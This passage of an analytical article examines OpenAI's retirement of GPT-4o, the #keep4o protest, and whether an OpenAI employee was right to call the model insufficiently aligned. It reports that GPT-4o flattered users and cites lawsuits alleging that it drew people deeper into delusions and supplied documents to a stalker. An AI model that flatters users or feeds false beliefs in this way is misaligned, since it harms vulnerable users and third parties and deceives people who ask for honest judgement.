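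More important for roon's claim, the study's six measures do not include sycophancy, and none of its 14 conversations is about a delusion. OpenAI began with psychosis and mania when it revised how GPT-5 responds in sensitive conversations, because these emergencies are relatively common and tend to be severe. The users' messages were also fixed in advance, so the study could not show a model drawing someone deeper into a false belief over weeks, as the lawsuits allege happened. Keeman and Keeman used GPT-4o through the API and do not say which version, while the protesters used it through ChatGPT, which has its own instructions and remembers past conversations. No human experts checked the scores, and Michael Keeman founded the company that sells the scoring tool.

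### Aligned by which standard?

If alignment means giving users what they want, roon's claim looks weak for the users who opposed him. The #keep4o movement has published more than 1,070 testimonials. One is from a musician who lost the use of an arm and writes, "today, through 4o, I write again". Another user, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". Some testimonials claim more than their writers could know, such as one that credits two weeks with GPT-4o for ending a five-year bowel complaint, but many others describe things people can judge for themselves. GPT-4o could still fail by this standard, because someone who asks for an honest opinion and gets flattery has not got what they wanted and may never find out.

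The claim is stronger when judged by users' interests, but whether it holds depends on how one weighs a few grave harms against many modest benefits. Suppose a model helps 999 people a little and badly harms one. Someone who adds up benefits and harms might call it aligned on balance, while someone who thinks no product should push a vulnerable person towards a breakdown would not. I find the second view more plausible for a product offered to hundreds of millions of people, because even a tiny rate of grave harm means many victims.

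The strongest support for roon's claim is that GPT-4o followed OpenAI's Model Spec less often than its successors did on the company's own, imperfect test. Roon may have meant "aligned" in this sense, since OpenAI says its testers ask whether a model's replies feel "aligned with the values we've articulated". Critics can answer that "insufficiently aligned" then means only "does not obey OpenAI", which gives a user no reason to want the model gone. That objection is fair for some rules but weaker for those on flattery and on users' real-world ties, which exist to protect users. OpenAI, which employs roon, also chose the rewards that made GPT-4o flatter people, so if the model was insufficiently aligned, the company was responsible.

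The first two standards do not cover the harm alleged in the stalking lawsuit. If the allegations are true, GPT-4o gave the man the documents he wanted and harmed a woman who was not a user. A fair judgement of the model has to count people like her as well.

### Whether it had to die

Even if roon was right about GPT-4o, that alone would not justify his wish to see it retired. OpenAI could have kept the model for adults who understood the risks, with better detection of crises. Whether that would have been better depends on what GPT-4o offered that its replacement, GPT-5, did not. If most users could get the same help from GPT-5, they would lose little when GPT-4o was retired, but many said they could not.

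Roon himself has given a reason to take that complaint seriously. He thinks retraining a model will not reproduce its personality because, according to The Decoder's report of his view, each run involves different choices in "model space". For example, if two styles of reply score equally well in reinforcement learning, the one that happens to come up more often early on may be strengthened more often and so become still more common.

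A simple game shows how much luck can affect the outcome. A bag starts with one red ball and one blue ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. After 100 draws the bag holds 102 balls, and it is exactly as likely to contain one red ball as 51. Real training is less erratic because some styles earn higher rewards than others, but luck can still determine traits that don't affect the reward.

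This weakens the suggestion that OpenAI should simply have trained a safer GPT-4o, since the result might not have felt like GPT-4o to the people who missed it. Retiring the model need not destroy it, because its weights, the numbers that training produces, can be stored and copied exactly. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes a campaigner's proposal that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights without its training data or methods. That would preserve the personality, but OpenAI could never withdraw the copies or pass their most sensitive conversations to a safer model. For anyone who shares roon's judgement, this would be worse than leaving GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

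## The final retirement and the continuing campaign, 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and the original GPT-5. It said GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered what people had missed, including a better personality, more support for creative work and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that most people had moved to GPT-5.2 and that 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day.

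Roon had wanted GPT-4o gone because he thought it was badly aligned, but OpenAI said it was retiring the model because few people used it and its successors had caught up. Worries about safety or liability may have played a part, but OpenAI did not mention sycophancy, delusions or the lawsuits in its announcement. It also promised to work on "overly cautious or preachy responses".

OpenAI retired GPT-4o on the scheduled date. TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* quotes Reddit users who wrote of AI friends being "erased" and of an "emotional and creative collapse". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) counts 641 days between GPT-4o's release and its retirement. It was ChatGPT's default for 451 of those days, longer than any model except the original ChatGPT model.

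### Who counts in the 0.1%

The #keep4o movement called the 0.1% figure "statistical gaslighting". It argued that OpenAI had calculated the figure as a share of about 800 million users, most of whom were on the free plan and could not select GPT-4o.

If only paying users could choose GPT-4o, the share of them who chose it is 0.1% divided by *s*, where *s* is the share of the counted users who pay. OpenAI's announcement didn't include a figure for *s*, so the values below are assumptions.

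| Assumed share of users who pay | Share of paying users choosing GPT-4o each day |
|---|---|
| 3% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 1% |

The total number of users cancels out of this calculation, but it affects how many people lost the model. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) applies the 0.1% to an estimated 100 million daily users and gets about 100,000 people. Applying it to the movement's figure of 800 million gives 800,000. The daily total seems more appropriate because the 0.1% describes what users choose "each day". Paying customers probably also open ChatGPT more often than others, which would make *s* larger among daily users and GPT-4o's share of paying customers smaller.

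The movement is therefore right that the figure understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it, perhaps by a factor of 10 to 30. But OpenAI's main point still holds, because even a 10% share of paying users would require that no more than 1% of the counted users were paying.

A Change.org petition, *Save GPT-4o*, adds that ChatGPT had for months been switching people to versions of GPT-5, and they had to switch back by hand. That would have lowered the count of daily GPT-4o users, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell by how much. A daily count also misses people who used GPT-4o once or twice a week.

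### Demands, petitions and cancellations

In its press release of 10 February, the movement demanded that OpenAI restore GPT-4o and the other retired models in ChatGPT, release the weights of their text-only versions, and publish a signed apology. The apology was to cover what the movement called false promises, the safety routing and the mockery of users by staff. The movement said members would cancel their subscriptions together on 13 February if OpenAI did not agree by the end of the previous day. It also asked the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to investigate.

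The movement's most serious accusation is that OpenAI gave its assurances of October 2025 to keep subscribers paying through the holidays while it was already planning the retirement. Its evidence is mostly timing. It cites an OpenAI spokesperson who said in late November that there was "no schedule for the removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT", about two months before the company announced one. The spokesperson could have been hiding a plan, but OpenAI could also have decided later. The complaint about notice is much stronger, because Altman had promised "plenty of notice" in August and users got 15 days.

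The movement also says that OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system instructions after the announcement, telling the model to "frame the transition to a newer model as positive, safe, and beneficial". It does not explain how it obtained this text. If the text is genuine, people who asked GPT-4o about its retirement received OpenAI's positive framing from a model that many of them trusted as a friend.

The largest petition asks OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available in ChatGPT and the API. Sophie Witt started it in April 2025, before the first removal. It had almost 21,000 signatures just after the retirement, according to TechRadar, and Gizmochina soon reported more than 22,000. By 11 October it had 23,930, according to 量子位, a Chinese technology outlet. Most of the signatures came by the end of February, and the total has grown slowly since.

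Petitions for the weights have attracted far fewer people. *Save GPT-4o*, which asks for a non-commercial research licence, had 472 signatures in October. *Open Source GPT-4o Petition* (Damore, 2026) reports that a separate petition had passed 1,234 signatures by 14 February, and cites xAI's 2024 release of the Grok-1 weights as a precedent. Most supporters seem to want the model back in the product they already use. Running such a model from its weights takes expensive hardware and some skill.

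The number of subscribers who cancelled is unknown. Gizmochina reports that many threatened to and a few already had, and quotes one who wrote, "No 4o, no money." Quiroz-Gutierrez describes other users setting up their own versions of GPT-4o at home and training them using the original through the API. On 28 February, more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, with hundreds of paper cranes and written accounts of how GPT-4o had helped in daily life.

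### The campaign's survey

The movement used its survey of 604 people to answer the charge that GPT-4o isolates its users. The movement reported that 75% said the model had increased their real-world human connections and 1% reported worse social outcomes. Among those who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid, for example because of a disability, 47% said their licensed therapist viewed this use positively, and none reported a negative view. None of these users said GPT-5.2 met their accessibility needs.

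These percentages describe only the people who answered, and people who felt that GPT-4o had harmed them had little reason to answer a survey by a campaign to save it. If 100 of 1,000 users became more isolated, and one of them responded along with 90 of the other 900, about 1% of respondents would be more isolated, compared with 10% of all users. The therapists' views are also second-hand, and patients may be more likely to mention a habit they expect their therapist to approve of.

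The movement also claims, based on an R² of 8.4% to 12.1%, that improvement in users' "life state" had an effect size comparable to that of antidepressants and exercise. R² is the share of the variation in one set of survey answers that another set predicts. Trials of antidepressants randomly assign people to the drug or a placebo, so researchers can separate the drug's effect from other causes. The survey had no such comparison group, so its R² cannot show that GPT-4o caused any improvement.

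The survey is more useful as a list of needs that OpenAI could check. If disabled users say that GPT-5.2 fails them at specific tasks, the company can test the model on those tasks, regardless of how those users came to take the survey.

### Mockery by staff

Many users were angry at how OpenAI's employees talked about them. According to the movement, one employee, Yilei Qian, had ChatGPT analyse a paying customer's criticism in November 2025. Qian then posted the result, which described the customer as "frustrated, dismissive, and resentful", and wrote "Poor 5.1" in sympathy with the new model. On 30 January, the day after OpenAI announced the retirement, another employee, Stephan Casas, posted an invitation to a "4o Funeral Celebration" on a San Francisco beach. The invitation credited GPT-4o with having "brought the em dash back in style". Both posts were later deleted, and the movement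 cites copies on Reddit.

On 8 February, five days before the retirement, Roon parodied the Sermon on the Mount and remarked that he loved to kick the "hornets nest". Wu dates the "insufficiently aligned" sentence in Roon's earlier post to 6 November 2025 and notes that a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced it word for word eight days later, so the movement is no longer the only source for its date and wording. In July 2026 Roon signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* as "Member of Technical Staff, OpenAI"; signatories had to prove where they worked.

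The movement calls this "institutionalized cruelty". Posts by three employees do not establish a company policy, but OpenAI itself had made a similar joke. Wu notes that the company asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration in August 2025. A mock funeral for old software may have seemed harmless to the engineers who made it, but such jokes must have looked like contempt to someone who was losing a companion.

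### What 61,846 posts were about

Wu, an independent researcher, published a much larger study of the movement in August 2026. It covers 61,846 public posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from 6,270 accounts and in 38 languages, between 1 August 2025 and 31 March 2026. It excludes replies, reposts and quote posts. Posting peaked around the February retirement.

Wu wrote definitions for each category, tested them on samples, and had GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, apply them to every post. The model first set aside 4,427 posts that made no sense on their own. It then labeled each of the remaining 57,419 with one main theme, up to two reasons for keeping GPT-4o, and any demands.

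| Main theme | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's response and trust in the company | 15.3% |
| Experiences with GPT-4o, including companionship, practical help and loss | 14.9% |
| Organising the campaign | 10.9% |
| Users' rights and AI governance | 9.7% |
| What made GPT-4o distinctive | 9.5% |
| Routing, safety settings and other changes to the model | 7.9% |
| Notice, replacement and the handling of the transition | 6.7% |
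| Alternatives to GPT-4o | 2.3% |
| No clear main theme | 22.8% |

On these figures, companionship was the main subject of fewer than 15% of posts, since the theme that contains it also includes creative work and practical help. But someone who is grieving can write a post about OpenAI's broken promises, and the table would list that post only under broken promises.

Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason, 36.7% appealed to trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship. Including posts that praised GPT-4o's way of talking raises the share to 54%, with posts that gave both reasons counted once. Posts that appealed to users' rights or the public good make up 46% by the same method, and some posts belong to both groups. Relational attachment was therefore the most common single reason, but most posts did not give it, which agrees with Lai's smaller study of the August posts.

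Of the 27,560 posts containing a demand, 46% were from users who wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% were from users who wanted access to GPT-4o. Only 3.5% contained demands for long-term preservation or independent use, the category that includes releasing the weights.

People who see the protest as mainly about companionship can reply that these arguments were made in public, and that someone who misses a companion may write about consumer rights because strangers take that more seriously. Wu accepts that the study records stated reasons, not motives. The average account also wrote almost ten posts, so the shares are a better measure of what the campaign published than of what its members believed.

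The classification also needs more checking, so small differences between rows of the table mean little. Wu has tested the reasons on 200 posts, with five models and one human reader. For the six main reasons, the reader's agreement with the majority of the models was moderate to good, with kappas from 0.52 to 0.80. Nobody has yet tested the themes or the demands in this way.

### API shutdowns and later models

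After OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, developers could still use the model through the API. The version that most users knew from ChatGPT was available there as chatgpt-4o-latest until OpenAI shut it down on 17 February. Wu points out that OpenAI never offered a dated snapshot (a fixed copy) of this version. The newest snapshot is from November 2024, before the updates of spring 2025, so people who have used GPT-4o through the API since the shutdown have been using an older version than the one they had in ChatGPT.

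On its *Deprecations* page, where it announces API shutdowns, OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, such as chat versions, but allows shorter notice if safety or compliance requires it. The table compares the API dates with OpenAI's retirements in ChatGPT. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, it counts from the earliest press reports, so the real notice may have been slightly longer.

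| Model | Announced | Access ends | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, final retirement | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT | by 17 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | at least 27 |
| GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT | by 24 November 2026 | 23 December 2026 | at least 29 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest in the API | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 |
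| GPT-4o snapshot of May 2024 in the API | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 |
| GPT-4o snapshots of August and November 2024 in the API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |

OpenAI has thus given ChatGPT users longer notice in practice, though still far less than developers get. The written minimum for developers did not change between August and November 2026, but OpenAI is giving less notice than that for the last GPT-4o snapshots, which it lists for shutdown on 14 January 2027, three months after the announcement. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that the company gave no reason. GPT-4.1 and two smaller models are due to shut down on the same day, so a safety problem specific to GPT-4o is an unlikely explanation.

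Retirements of later models have also drawn complaints. Jin (2026), in *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября*, reported GPT-5.5's removal less than five months after its April release. OpenAI told users to move to GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, according to 新智元's *永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026). The article's objection, which is unrelated to companionship, is that a forced move raises costs because newer models use more computation on each answer.

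Users who chose GPT-5.6 Sol will have had ten weeks before OpenAI retires it too. Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) reports protests on X over losing a favourite model. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) quotes users who call the change "painful" and says fans consider GPT-6.2 inferior. Some resistance to losing a familiar model therefore seems ordinary, and only part of the GPT-4o protest needs a special explanation.

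### The request for the weights

As access to GPT-4o has shrunk, some campaigners have turned to preserving it. In late July 2026 a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, asked OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows almost any use. The coalition argued that OpenAI itself had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy in its August 2024 safety report.

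Those ratings don't answer roon's objection well, because none of the three covers flattery or the encouragement of delusions. The report also predates the requested version by seven months. If the coalition means the late March update, it is asking for the model that OpenAI restored after the April rollback and that Altman had described as too sycophantic.

On 7 October, BlueBeba, a long-standing campaigner, proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights without the training data or methods. BlueBeba also wants OpenAI to adopt a general policy for archiving retired models, and complained that the company considers GPT-4o obsolete but still valuable enough to withhold its weights forever. Both can be true, since a model that is no longer worth running for customers could still help competitors or harm users.

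In July, OpenAI joined Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM and Meta in signing an industry letter supporting open weights, according to 第一财经's *AI进化速递丨OpenAI签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信* (2026). But 量子位 reported on 11 October that the company had never responded to the campaign's requests for GPT-4o.

The coalition had also asked OpenAI to at least promise not to delete the model. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. It also kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026. A promise to store GPT-4o would not restore anyone's companion, but it would let OpenAI bring the model back later while keeping control of it.
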